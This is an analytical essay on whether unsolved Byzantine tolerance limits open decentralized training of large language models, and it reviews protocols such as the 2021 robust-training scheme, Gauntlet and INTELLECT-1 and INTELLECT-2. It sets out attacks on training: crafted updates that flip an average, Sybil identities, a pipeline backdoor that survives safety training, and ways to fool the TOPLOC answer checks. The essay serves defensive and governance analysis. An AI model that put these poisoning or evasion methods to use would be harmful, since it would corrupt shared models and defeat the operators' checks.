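# Whether unsolved Byzantine tolerance limits open, permissionless training of capable AI models

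## What it means to let anyone join a training run

Decentralized training means training one AI model on hardware that belongs to many independent parties and communicates over the ordinary internet. Companies normally train large language models in data centres, where one company controls thousands of chips connected by very fast links. Since about the beginning of 2024, a group of startups has been trying decentralized training instead. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimated that the most prominent of them had raised around $145 million in venture capital. The startups hope to pool machines to produce models that no single contributor could afford, outside the control of the largest companies.

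Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish decentralized training from single-owner distributed training, in which one company spreads a run over several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. The techniques overlap, but only decentralized training requires asking whether a participant is hostile, because each participant, or peer, may be a stranger, and what it sends into the run may be wrong.

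### How peers share the work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In each step of training, a computer runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted the text (the loss), works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss (the gradient), and makes those changes. A big run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

The simplest way to spread the work is data parallelism. Every peer holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The peers then average their gradients and all apply the same average, which keeps the copies identical. This can happen at every step inside a data centre, but not over home internet connections. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, considers a model of 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, and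 a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One exchange of gradients would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 exchanges in the run would take about 5,000 years.

Participants can get round this by exchanging updates much less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each of eight workers trained its own copy of the model for 500 steps without communicating, then sent only the total change in its parameters. A model of 150 million parameters trained this way did slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same data and computation, and needed 500 times less communication. The method does make training less efficient, and the loss seems to grow with the number of participants. Drawing on later measurements, Epoch AI estimates that the loss at eight nodes is equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, and its naive extrapolation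 to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of six.

Douillard and colleagues called the accumulated change an "outer gradient". Most decentralized projects now say pseudo-gradient. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, a report on a 72-billion-parameter model that peers trained over the internet, define it by a subtraction:

Δ = θ(start of round) − θ(after 30 local steps)

Here θ is the full list of parameters. Each peer compresses its Δ by a factor of more than 146 before sending it. The peers then average everyone's Δ, scale the average by a learning rate, and subtract the result from the shared model, and the next round begins.

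Pseudo-gradients pose a security problem because they don't show how a peer produced them. To be certain how one was produced, a recipient would have to repeat all thirty steps on the same text. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) had already pointed out the same dilemma for ordinary gradients in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Participants can't tell whether an update came from real data unless they redo each other's computation, and then there is little point in distributing it.

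Data parallelism also requires every peer to have enough memory for the entire model, which excludes most consumer hardware once models become large. Pipeline parallelism removes that requirement by cutting the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and giving each peer one stage. The first peer receives the text, and each peer passes its layers' output (the activations) to the next. After the last stage produces the loss, gradients travel back through the same chain. In practice, projects combine the two methods by giving several peers a copy of each stage.

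Under data parallelism, a bad peer can corrupt an update, which the other peers' updates at least dilute. Under pipeline parallelism, it can corrupt the input to the next peer, so honest peers downstream also produce strange output and may be blamed for it. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan et al., 2026), a paper from the decentralized-training company Pluralis Research, measured this effect on a 600-million-parameter model trained on 128 workers. A quarter of the workers at each stage were hostile, though not all of them attacked at once. When they sent zeros in place of activations and nobody checked, the final loss was 11.8, compared with 3.8 for an undisturbed run. The paper's proposed defense catches this attack every time, but it routes all traffic through trusted verifiers and assumes that honest peers hold the first and last layers, so a run that relies on it can't open those roles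 to strangers.

### What one bad peer can do to an average

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all. The term covers malice as well as faulty chips and badly configured machines, because the other participants often can't tell which they are facing. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2022) treats such participants as the main obstacle to volunteer training, since a single peer that sends wrong updates, deliberately or by mistake, can undo the whole group's progress.

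Suppose 20 peers train a model with one parameter by averaging their updates. If 19 honest peers send +1 and one Byzantine peer sends −39, the sum is −20 and the mean is −1. The model moves as far as it would have if all 20 peers had sent +1, but in the opposite direction.

An attacker who knows what the other peers will send can calculate the −39 by multiplying the average it wants by the number of peers and subtracting the others' total: 20 × (−1) − 19 = −39. For an average of +500, it would send 9,981. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this works for a model of any size and for any weighted average with fixed non-zero weights. Weighting therefore can't help unless someone knows which peer to give a weight of zero.

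In order of size, the 20 values are −39 followed by nineteen +1s, so their median, unlike their mean, is +1. It would still be +1 if the attacker sent minus one billion. Robust aggregation means combining the updates by a rule like this, which a minority can't push arbitrarily far. A cruder option is to shrink oversized updates before averaging. If the −39 is cut to the same size as the others, it becomes −1 and the mean is +0.9.

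In real training, honest peers train on different text, so their updates differ across billions of parameters, and an attacker can hide among those differences. Several attackers can all push the model in the same direction while each stays within the spread of honest updates. Even without attackers, taking the median of each parameter separately failed to train the model properly in an image-classification test by Gorbunov and colleagues.

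Robust rules also have a limit that no refinement of the median removes, because they work by counting peers. If 11 of the 20 send −1, the median is −1 and the mean is also negative. The important quantity is therefore the attacker fraction, the share of peers (or of the updates that count) that is Byzantine. Blanchard, Gorbunov, Dolatabadi and their colleagues all assume that this share stays below one half, and some defences need it to be much lower.

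On an open network, an attacker can increase the fraction of peers it controls by registering more identities, which is called a Sybil attack. One attacker among 20 peers is 5%. If it registers nineteen more identities, it holds 20 of 39 places, a majority, without persuading or corrupting anyone. The obvious defence would be to check who people are, but an open run has chosen not to do that.

Peers can also produce the same pattern out of greed, without wanting to do harm. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that scores peers' updates and pays for them in cryptocurrency tokens. One problem the design had to address was a peer registering several times and uploading identical pseudo-gradients to be paid repeatedly for the same work.

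### Damage that shows and damage that doesn't

So far the harm has been sabotage, which makes the model worse at predicting text and so raises its loss. Sabotage is expensive, but the operator (the organisation that started the run) can see the loss rise and go back to a saved copy of the model, even without knowing who was responsible.

Another kind of harm is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is in the input. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from the decentralized-computing company Gensyn, showed that a peer controlling only one of four pipeline stages could plant one. The loss hardly differed from that of a clean run. When the cue was present, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 80% to 6%, and after a further round of safety training the backdoor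 still worked on more than 60% of them. The model had only one billion parameters, the attack took place during fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts an already trained model, and the paper did not test defences. I wouldn't read the percentages as a forecast for a large model trained from scratch.

The difficulty is more general, because many defences measure loss. Gauntlet scores an update mainly by how much the loss drops when a validator, the party that checks peers' work, applies it. The remaining risks that Lidin and colleagues list include malicious behaviour that the scoring fails to detect and a single damaging update that gets in before the score falls. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too subtle for their detector do little harm, and their experiments mostly bear this out, but by harm they mean a higher loss or failure to converge, so their argument doesn't cover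 a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged. A claim that a protocol "tolerates" attackers is worth little unless it specifies which of these two harms it covers.

### Four permissions

Projects that let strangers join call themselves permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the published technical requirements can take part without having their identity approved. The opposite is a whitelisted run, in which the operator approves peers by name. A vetted consortium is a group of known organisations that train together and approve new members.

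The trouble with "permissionless" is that a training run has several doors, and it is common to open one and describe the building as open. At least four permissions need separate answers:

- to contribute work, that is, to take the current model, train it and send in the result;
- to have that work counted in the shared model;
- to check other peers' work or combine it;
- to admit and exclude peers, or to stop the run.

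In Gauntlet's first public run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, anyone with an internet connection could register and submit pseudo-gradients without approval, but one party had a great deal of power over whose work counted. Only the 15 top-scoring peers in each round had their work counted. The scoring was done by validators, who had to put tokens at risk as a deposit. The validator with the largest deposit supplied both the list of top peers and the saved copies of the model from which newcomers started. Lidin and colleagues call this the first truly permissionless run of its kind, which seems right as far as contributing work is concerned. They present the reliance on one validator as a simplification that later versions could remove.

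The same word can also cause disagreement about a single project. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the company's Psyche network as infrastructure that "allows anyone to participate in training". In their report on Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues classify the run that trained the Consilience model on Psyche as whitelisted. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a network can be open by design while a particular run on it is closed.

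Technical requirements can also be a barrier. Each peer in the Covenant-72B run was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, which ordinary volunteers don't have at home.

In a related distinction, Kryś and colleagues call a run algorithmically centralised if the copies of the model synchronise through one server, and operationally centralised if one organisation assigns and monitors the work. They found in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. The last permission on the list probably matters most to a government, because a regulator can address an order to whoever can exclude peers or stop the run. Every run below needs to be judged on all four permissions.

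### The argument in three claims

Compute governance regulates AI through the chips, data centres and amounts of computation that training needs. It works best when large training runs happen in a few visible places under a few known owners. The argument tested here is that decentralized training threatens compute governance less than it appears to, because strangers can't safely train a serious model together. The argument consists of three claims.

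The tolerance claim is that no known protocol neutralises every attack by Byzantine peers at the scale of a large language model. The vetting claim is that this limitation pushes serious runs toward whitelists and vetted consortia. The governability claim is that, as a result, frontier-class training (on the scale of the largest models of the day) can still be regulated.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. Even if tolerance is unsolved, an operator might let anyone contribute, do the checking itself, and accept some remaining risk. The vetting claim would then be false or at least too simple. Epoch AI expects that trust and coordination problems won't ultimately prevent training at scale, although the supporting note in its article covers unreliable and mismatched hardware and doesn't mention malicious peers. Operators might also restrict access for reasons unrelated to attackers,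 such as a shortage of peers with good enough machines. The runs would then be vetted, but better defences would not open them.

Vetting peers doesn't guarantee that a regulator can govern the run. The operator, rather than a regulator, chooses which peers to approve, and the members of a consortium may be in several countries. Kryś and colleagues also describe an evasion in which one actor splits a run into smaller jobs at different cloud providers so that each stays below a reporting threshold. That actor rents every machine, so it doesn't have to deal with Byzantine peers.

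Governments could still be able to regulate frontier training for now even if the tolerance problem were completely solved. Epoch AI attributes their ability to do so to scale, since at the end of 2025 the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, also expects in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that governments should still be able to keep track of who trains frontier models, though a shift to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could make this harder. If scale is the real constraint, a large enough pool of trusted hardware could put frontier training beyond governments' control even without defences against Byzantine peers.

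## The 2021 protocol that tolerates a minority of attackers

In 2021, Gorbunov and colleagues released an apparent counterexample to the tolerance claim, a protocol with which strangers can train a model together without a trusted server or peer. They proved that training still converges when a limited share of the peers is Byzantine, and concluded that volunteers or small companies could pool their hardware without screening every participant. If that holds for large language models, it also casts doubt on the vetting claim.

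The protocol relies on a robust average to limit how far attackers can push the model in a single step, and on random checks to expel them if they keep trying.

### How the peers combine their updates

The protocol uses data parallelism, so every peer holds the whole model. Every peer also has the same public dataset, and a public random seed determines which examples each peer must process at each step. Anyone with the seed and the current model can therefore repeat another peer's work.

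With 16 peers, a step runs as follows:

1. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into 16 parts and broadcasts a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change at all, so the peer can't alter its answer later.
2. Every peer sends its first part to peer 1, its second part to peer 2, and so on. Peer 1 ends up with 16 versions of the first part and checks them against the hashes.
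3. Peer 1 combines the 16 versions by a robust rule, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone. The other peers do the same with their parts.
4. Each peer joins the combined parts into one gradient and updates its copy of the model.

This division of labour keeps traffic low. Each peer sends roughly as many numbers as the gradient contains, whereas a central server would have to handle that many for every peer. The security checks add traffic that grows with the square of the number of peers but doesn't depend on the size of the model. With 1,000 peers, the checks add on the order of a million numbers per peer, which is small compared with a gradient of several billion.

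The robust rule, centered clipping, looks for a value x at which the differences between x and the peers' updates cancel out, after it has shrunk every long difference to a maximum length τ:

Σ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

Here gᵢ is the update from peer i, and ‖gᵢ − x‖ is its distance from x. An update within τ of x counts in full, as it would in a mean. Beyond τ, an update has a fixed influence no matter how far away it is, as it would in a median.

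In the earlier example, 19 honest peers send +1 and one attacker sends −39. If τ is 1, the honest peers pull the result x up with a total force of 19 × (1 − x) and the attacker pulls it down with a force of 1, so x is about 0.95. If τ is 10, x falls to about 0.47, and if τ is 40, the rule clips nothing and returns the ordinary mean of −1.

### How the peers catch a cheat

Even with clipping, an attacker could skew training a little at every step. To prevent this, the peers draw a shared random number after each step and use it to pick a few validators and an equal number of peers to check. Each validator skips computing its own next gradient, recomputes the gradient of the peer it is checking, and compares the hashes.

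The draw has to be fair, so each peer broadcasts a hash of a secret random string and reveals the string only after all the peers have broadcast their hashes. The peers then combine the strings to make the draw. An attacker has already committed to its gradient by then, so it can't behave well only when someone is about to check it.

If the hashes differ, the validator accuses the peer it checked, and every other peer repeats the calculation. If the accused peer cheated, they ban it and any peer that covered for it. If the gradient was correct, they ban the accuser, so an attacker loses an identity by making a false accusation. A dishonest validator can still approve a bad gradient at no risk, but it can't assign itself to check an accomplice.

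Peers can also cheat when they combine the parts, and no other peer has all 16 versions to check the result against. The protocol uses the equation above to detect this. After the results are fixed, the peers draw a random direction, and each broadcasts one number, the component of its clipped difference along that direction. These numbers add up to zero if the combining peer was honest. A false result gives a different sum unless an accomplice misreports its number, and a validator that recomputes the accomplice's work will notice the misreport.

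Some misbehaviour leaves no proof, such as a peer refusing to send data to one victim. The victim can have the offender removed, but only by leaving the run as well. Each exchange removes at least one attacker and at most one honest peer, so the attackers' share falls if most peers are honest. With seven attackers among 16 peers, removing one from each side leaves six among 14, and the attackers' share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

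Once such a run has started, no operator holds any of the four permissions. Randomly chosen peers check the others' work, and peers ban one another on evidence that all of them can verify. A regulator would have nobody obvious to address except whoever published the software and the data.

### A ban is worth what a new identity costs

The peers ban a cryptographic key, but the person behind it can easily generate another. If the new key gives immediate access to the run, the ban barely interrupts the attack. Because keys are so easy to generate, one person can also easily pose as many peers, which is known as a Sybil attack.

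Gorbunov and colleagues propose that new peers earn admission by doing computation on probation. A new peer computes gradients on its assigned examples and publishes a signed hash of each, but the others leave its gradients out of the average. Random validators recompute some of them. After T of its gradients have passed, the peer becomes trusted and its gradients are included in the average. It must still publish a hash at every step, since one missing or wrong hash leads to a ban. The number of peers on probation can't exceed half the number of trusted peers, and any other newcomers wait in a queue.

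Suppose an attacker with one graphics chip (GPU) splits its time equally between two identities. Each does honest work in only half of the steps, so if T is 10, each has a 0.5¹⁰ chance, or about one in a thousand, of passing probation. A single identity that uses the whole GPU always passes. Creating more identities therefore gains the attacker almost nothing, and its influence stays roughly proportional to its hardware.

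The scheme works only if attackers control less than half of the run's computing power. The actual limit is somewhat lower, because attackers who validate each other can skip the work and use the time they save to support extra identities. A small project may be easy to outspend. The protocol's main language-model test ran on 16 modest GPUs, so an attacker could have gained a majority by renting 17 of the same type.

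Honest newcomers have to serve the same probation as attackers. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest that T should be large enough for the model to recover from one attack before the banned peers can start another. In their tests with almost half the peers hostile, a probation of 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the longest recovery. In a 90-day run, that would mean nine days of work that doesn't count, and a volunteer whose connection drops could have to start again. With about a fifth of the peers hostile, a probation of 1% was enough, which would be less than a day in the same run.

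A project could instead require a deposit of money, which a peer loses if a check catches it cheating. If each cheat has a 5% chance of being caught, cheating loses money on average only if the deposit is more than 19 times the gain from one successful cheat. That could stop peers who fake work to get paid, but someone who wants to ruin the model may regard the deposit as a reasonable expense. Whitelisting makes it harder for banned attackers to return, which better averaging doesn't do, because a verified name is harder to replace than computation or a modest deposit. A banned company can't easily come back as a different company.

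### What the proof covers and what the experiments tested

The convergence proof applies to a list of peers that can shrink but not grow. Gorbunov and colleagues describe the scheme for admitting new peers as a heuristic and don't extend the proof to it, so the protocol has no rigorous guarantee when newcomers can join.

For a loss function of the general kind that neural networks have, the number of steps needed to bring the expected squared size of the gradient down to ε² is at most of the order of

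LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + nbσ²/(mε²)

L measures how sharply the gradient can change, Δ₀ is the gap between the initial loss and a lower bound on it, and σ² is the noise in the gradients. There are n peers, b attackers and m validators per step. The first two terms come from ordinary training, and the third comes from the attackers. As the target ε shrinks, 1/ε⁴ grows much faster than 1/ε², so the attackers' contribution eventually becomes negligible. They can do only limited damage because each can cheat only about n/m times on average before an honest validator catches it.

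This formula covers the realistic case in which honest peers don't know how many attackers are active. For this case, the proof uses the ordinary mean without clipping. If more than half of the peers report that a combined part is too far from their own, everyone checks the calculation. That vote limits the damage in one step, and bans limit the number of damaging steps. The guarantee depends on bans being permanent, because an attacker that can always return under a new name can keep adding damaging steps.

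The proof also covers far fewer attackers than the experiments did. The protocol's general description assumes that less than half of the peers are Byzantine, but the main theorems require that at most 10% of the peers not validating in that step are Byzantine, and one variant allows 15%. With 16 peers, the 10% limit permits one attacker, while the main experiments used seven, or 44%.

The 10% limit doesn't apply to every aggregation rule. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the same limit for the existing proof about centered clipping. It also proves that a rule based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) can work for any attacker fraction below one half, if the rule first averages the updates in small random groups. The proof for centered clipping is loose, bounding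 the squared error by about 4,000 times the attacker fraction times the squared spread of honest updates. At 10% attackers, that is 400 times the squared spread, which shows that the damage is finite but not that it is small.

The experiments are therefore the main evidence about large minorities of attackers. In the first, 16 peers trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked together at every step until the others banned them, usually within 150 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues tried six attacks, some of them crude, such as sending the true gradient reversed and multiplied by 1,000. In the subtlest, called "a little is enough", the attackers agreed on a shift small enough to stay within the normal spread of honest updates.

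With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough against every attack except "a little is enough", which required two. After the bans, the model quickly regained its earlier accuracy. Without attackers, strong clipping reduced accuracy by 0.6% on average after 25,000 steps, and weaker clipping did not reduce it. The other defences in the comparison, including two kinds of median, failed against most of the attacks even with a trusted server.

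The second experiment is closer to open language-model training. Sixteen machines spent two to three days training ALBERT-large, a language model whose layers share parameters, so the machines had little data to send. Seven of the machines were malicious, and there was one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been trained to the same point from scratch. The experiment left out the "a little is enough" attack because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step, which is hard to do efficiently on real machines. Gorbunov and colleagues also report that the protocol remained efficient in a test with 64 machines.

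These results are good evidence that the protocol withstands sabotage by a fixed group of attackers on a small model, but the experiments didn't test for backdoors. In principle, recomputation is better at catching backdoors than a score based on loss, such as Gauntlet's, because a validator compares the gradient itself and will notice a false one even if the loss looks normal. But an attacker may get several updates in before anyone checks them, and the experiments don't show whether a few clipped updates are enough to plant a backdoor.

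### Limits on any rule that only compares updates

Once attackers make up half of the peers, no rule that only compares updates can reliably identify the honest half, because the two halves could swap roles without changing what the rule receives.

A trusted outside party can remove this limit, but only if it has some knowledge of the correct answer. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) relies on two servers that follow the rules and don't collude. It still tolerates only a minority of attackers, because the servers' role is to keep the updates private and they can only compare the updates with one another. A trusted party that recomputed the work could expose cheats even if they were the majority, since it wouldn't need to rely on agreement among participants. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, the validators are ordinary peers, so a majority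 of attackers would control most of the checking and could bias the random draw.

Even a small minority can do lasting harm if honest peers have different data. Suppose 20 peers each report the value of one parameter that best fits their own data. Eighteen report 0 and two report 10. If the two are honest and have unusual data, perhaps text in a rare language, the best shared value is the mean, 1. If they are attackers, it is 0. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

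Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let δ be the attacker fraction and ζ² a bound on the average squared difference between an honest peer's gradient and the honest average. For any training method, there are cases where the expected squared gradient stays above a constant times δζ². In the example, ζ² is 9 if all 20 peers are honest. With δ at 0.1, δζ² is 0.9, and the unavoidable squared error of 0.25 is a little over a quarter of that. Doubling the attacker fraction would double the theorem's lower bound, and longer training wouldn't reduce it.

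Robust rules can do worse than plain averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 25 workers, each with only some of the digits. Five attackers only copied one honest worker, which gave its digits too much weight. Plain averaging still reached 93% accuracy. The median of each parameter reached 64%, and Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 37%. Averaging the updates in random pairs before applying either rule raised the median's accuracy to 79% and Krum's to 53%. Pairing makes honest updates more alike, but it can also double the share of contaminated inputs. Centered clipping performed well with or without pairing.

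The floor can disappear if a model is large enough to fit every honest peer's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero together, and an attacker stands out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the true optimum, provided the differences between peers are small enough for the fraction of attackers. They consider such a fit typical of realistic deep learning. It is less clear that a language model achieves one, since it often sees most of its text only once and never predicts it perfectly.

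When the training data is public text, there is a simpler way to avoid the error floor. Gorbunov and colleagues let every peer draw from the same dataset, so a validator can check that a peer used the examples it was given. The floor is therefore a serious obstacle for hospitals that want to train on private records, but much less of one for an open run on web text.

### What research in 2025 and 2026 improved

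Recent work has mostly made robust averaging more private and easier to scale. Participants who want to hide their data can add random noise to their updates, but the noise also hides attackers. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) reduces this conflict by giving each pair of participants a shared secret seed. One adds noise generated from the seed and the other subtracts it, so most of the noise cancels out in the total. With few attackers, the results on two small image datasets came close to those of a method that trusts the server with everyone's data. The server must still follow the protocol, and fewer than half of the participants can be attackers.

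*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) removes the server. It arranges the participants in a tree of small committees, which find the median without seeing individual values, by repeatedly counting how many lie below a trial number. In experiments with up to a million participants, the heaviest communication load on any participant was nearly a thousandth of that under the closest competing method.

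Open training on public text gains less from this than hospitals or phone users would, because the peers have few secrets to protect. GISKARD tolerates attackers only if they make up less than a quarter of the participants, and it takes the median of each parameter separately. In tests by Gorbunov and colleagues, that rule failed to train an image model even without attackers. Both new methods also start from a known set of participants whose keys an outside system has authenticated, so they make no progress since 2021 on stopping attackers who create many identities. Touat and colleagues also assume that the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol begins.

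### The price of recomputation

If validators recompute a random share q of all contributions, the checks use about q of the run's computation. A peer that cheats in k rounds escapes each check with probability 1 − q, so the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 5%, a peer that cheats in one round has a 5% chance of being caught. That chance rises to 64% after 20 dishonest rounds and 95% after 59. Raising q to 10% increases the chance over 20 rounds to 88%, but doubles the amount of checking.

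The formula assumes that the validators are honest. In the image experiment, two validators among 16 peers used an eighth of the computation and checked an eighth of the peers at each step. But only nine of the 15 peers that might check a given attacker were honest, so the attacker's actual chance of being caught was 7.5% per step, and it would last about 13 steps on average. That delay seems acceptable in a run with thousands of steps.

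The protocol looks much worse when peers take many local steps between exchanges, as they do in the low-communication methods that make training over the internet practical. A validator must then repeat every local step. The checks still use about q of the total compute, but each one takes as long as a round, so a bad update may enter the model before the check finishes.

Exchanging updates less often also leaves fewer rounds in which to catch a cheat. At q = 5%, a persistent cheat lasts 20 rounds on average. Those 20 rounds are a tiny part of a 15,000-step run with an exchange after every step. If the peers exchange updates only every 500 steps, as in the experiment by Douillard and colleagues, the same run has only 30 rounds, and the cheat could take part in two thirds of it.

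Two honest machines with different hardware may also get slightly different answers. Computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips and software versions add numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies compound over many local steps.

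Gorbunov and colleagues require hashes to match exactly, and mismatched hashes don't show whether two results were almost equal or completely different. Their language-model test used identical GPUs, but on mixed hardware the same rule could ban honest peers for rounding errors. A validator could compare the full updates and accept small differences, but attackers could then all push in the same direction within the permitted margin. Scoring an update by its effect on the loss, as Gauntlet does, avoids the need for matching results but no longer verifies that the peer did the work correctly. An operator could also require one type of chip and one software version, which would keep the exact check but exclude most volunteers.

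## The INTELLECT and Psyche runs and their approved participants

Recomputing a pseudo-gradient to check it takes about as much compute as producing it. Prime Intellect, a startup that builds tools for decentralized training, dealt with this problem differently in each of its three INTELLECT models. It trained the first, in 2024, with approved contributors and didn't check their updates. For the second, in 2025, it let strangers join but gave them work that takes much less compute to check. It trained the third centrally.

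### INTELLECT-1 trusted its peers

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (pieces of words) over 42 days in October and November 2024. The run began with four peers and grew to a maximum of 14, with 112 Nvidia H100 chips between them, on three continents. Thirty companies and individuals contributed machines at some point.

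Lidin and colleagues classify this run as permissioned, though the company's own description sounded more open. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute, but only through the company's platform, and promised to make it easier later for people to use their own hardware. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives an admission rule or a reason for having one. Approved contributors also weren't always publicly identified. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 26 contributors, most of them by online pseudonym. Prime Intellect may have known who the pseudonymous contributors were, but a regulator couldn't identify them from the report.

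The run had no protection against a hostile peer. After every 100 local steps, or about 38 minutes, the peers combined their pseudo-gradients with an ordinary mean, which a single attacker can shift to any value. To compute the mean, they passed running totals around a ring, and each peer added its own numbers before sending the total on. This reduces traffic, but no peer sees all the individual updates, which a median or another robust rule would need.

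The software also rounded the numbers to 8 bits and cut off values more than six standard deviations from their mean. Unlike the similar clipping used in robust aggregation, this doesn't restrain an attacker. The software calculates the cutoff from the same numbers it is about to send, so a peer that sends enormous numbers also raises the cutoff.

The safeguards in the report are meant to handle machines that crash. Each peer sent a signal every two seconds, and the run dropped any peer that was silent for six seconds. When four of 12 peers disappeared at once, the team had to return to a saved copy of the model.

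Two features would have made open admission awkward even if every volunteer had been honest. All peers had to join one private network, mainly because the communication software required it, though Jaghouar and colleagues also mention encryption as a benefit. The whole run also paused for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new peer downloaded the model. The other peers could have kept training during the download, but newcomers then caused small spikes in the loss, so the developers chose the more stable option. The pauses were manageable because new peers arrived only every few days. One arrival a day would have taken up 2–4% of the training time, and ten separate arrivals a day would have taken up 20–40%.

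INTELLECT-1 is therefore weak evidence for the vetting claim. Its developers approved contributors, but they justify their design mostly by reliability and bandwidth and don't discuss hostile peers.

### INTELLECT-2 let strangers write the answers

The second model used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, started with QwQ-32B, an existing model of 32 billion parameters, and a set of 285,000 mathematics and programming problems that software can mark automatically. Each round had four stages:

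1. Outside machines, called workers, downloaded a recent version of the model and used it to write answers. A full batch had 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in total.
2. The workers marked each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, subtracted a penalty for missing a requested length, and uploaded the answers with the marks.
3. Validators checked the uploads and rejected any that failed.
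4. A training cluster updated the model using the accepted answers, then sent the new version to the workers through relay servers.

Sending out each new version of the model took 14 minutes on average. The workers didn't wait for it, because they could write answers with a version two or more steps old. In a preliminary test on a much smaller model, a delay of up to four steps did no visible harm. Slow connections therefore matter less than they do when peers have to average their updates.

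Strangers could join only as workers. A volunteer installed software that tested the machine, registered it on a blockchain ledger, and waited for an invitation from the orchestrator, Prime Intellect's program for assigning tasks. In its launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, the company said that a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough, and that its new method for checking answers allowed it to open participation to anyone.

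Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes generated answers. These nodes used about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, or roughly four fifths of the run's total. Some of the volunteers were already familiar to the company. Of the 18 names that Jaghouar and colleagues thank, eight also appear in the acknowledgements for INTELLECT-1, and another matches the name of a co-author.

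Trusted machines performed all the checks and model updates, and the operator could also exclude workers. Jaghouar and colleagues say they used their own relay servers because direct exchange between workers would have been more complex and would have revealed workers' network addresses to each other, which could invite attacks. They kept the orchestrator central to simplify coordination and plan to replace it with a peer-to-peer system.

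The INTELLECT-2 paper doesn't explicitly say why the weight updates stayed on trusted machines. Security is an obvious possible reason, but so is memory. The paper notes that writing answers takes much less memory than training, which means many volunteers couldn't have computed the updates even if Prime Intellect had trusted them.

### How the validators checked an answer

A worker that wants credit without doing the work could run a smaller model or change the prompt. The main defence was TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed to check whether a company is serving its customers the model it claims to use.

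Before a language model chooses each token, its last layer produces a list of several thousand numbers. These activations depend on the model, the prompt and all the text so far, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the computation. The check has three steps:

1. After every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest activations, packs their values and positions into a record of 258 bytes, and uploads the record with the answer.
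2. The validator runs the finished text through the correct model and calculates the activations at the same points.
3. The validator compares the two sets. Computers store a number much like scientific notation, with an exponent for its size and a mantissa for its digits. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas are too far apart.

The margin allows for chips that round numbers differently. TOPLOC uses the largest activations because rounding affects them less than it affects small ones, which can cancel to exactly zero on one machine but not on another.

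In the tests by Ong and colleagues, honest answers never had more than 28 mismatched exponents, even when the worker and validator used different chips or software. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, in one case just a short order to praise tacos, produced at least 67 mismatches, and using the wrong model produced at least 125. The threshold of 38 therefore separated every honest answer from every dishonest one, but the tests included only fairly obvious prompt changes and model swaps.

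TOPLOC can't show which model wrote the text. A worker could let a small model write an answer, then run the answer through the large model once to produce a valid record. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and Jaghouar and colleagues added a check for it, along with several others:

- **Choice of tokens.** The validator looks at how likely the large model was to choose each token. If the large model wrote the answer, these likelihoods cluster near 1. If a smaller model wrote it, a second cluster appears near 0.
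- **Early stopping.** Long answers cost more to write, so a worker might cut them short. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%.
- **Choice of problems.** A worker might prefer easy problems or ones it has already solved. A formula based on its address, the training step and its number of earlier submissions determines which problems it gets, and the validator repeats the calculation.
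- **Format and range.** The file must load properly, and the marks and other reported numbers must fall within set limits.

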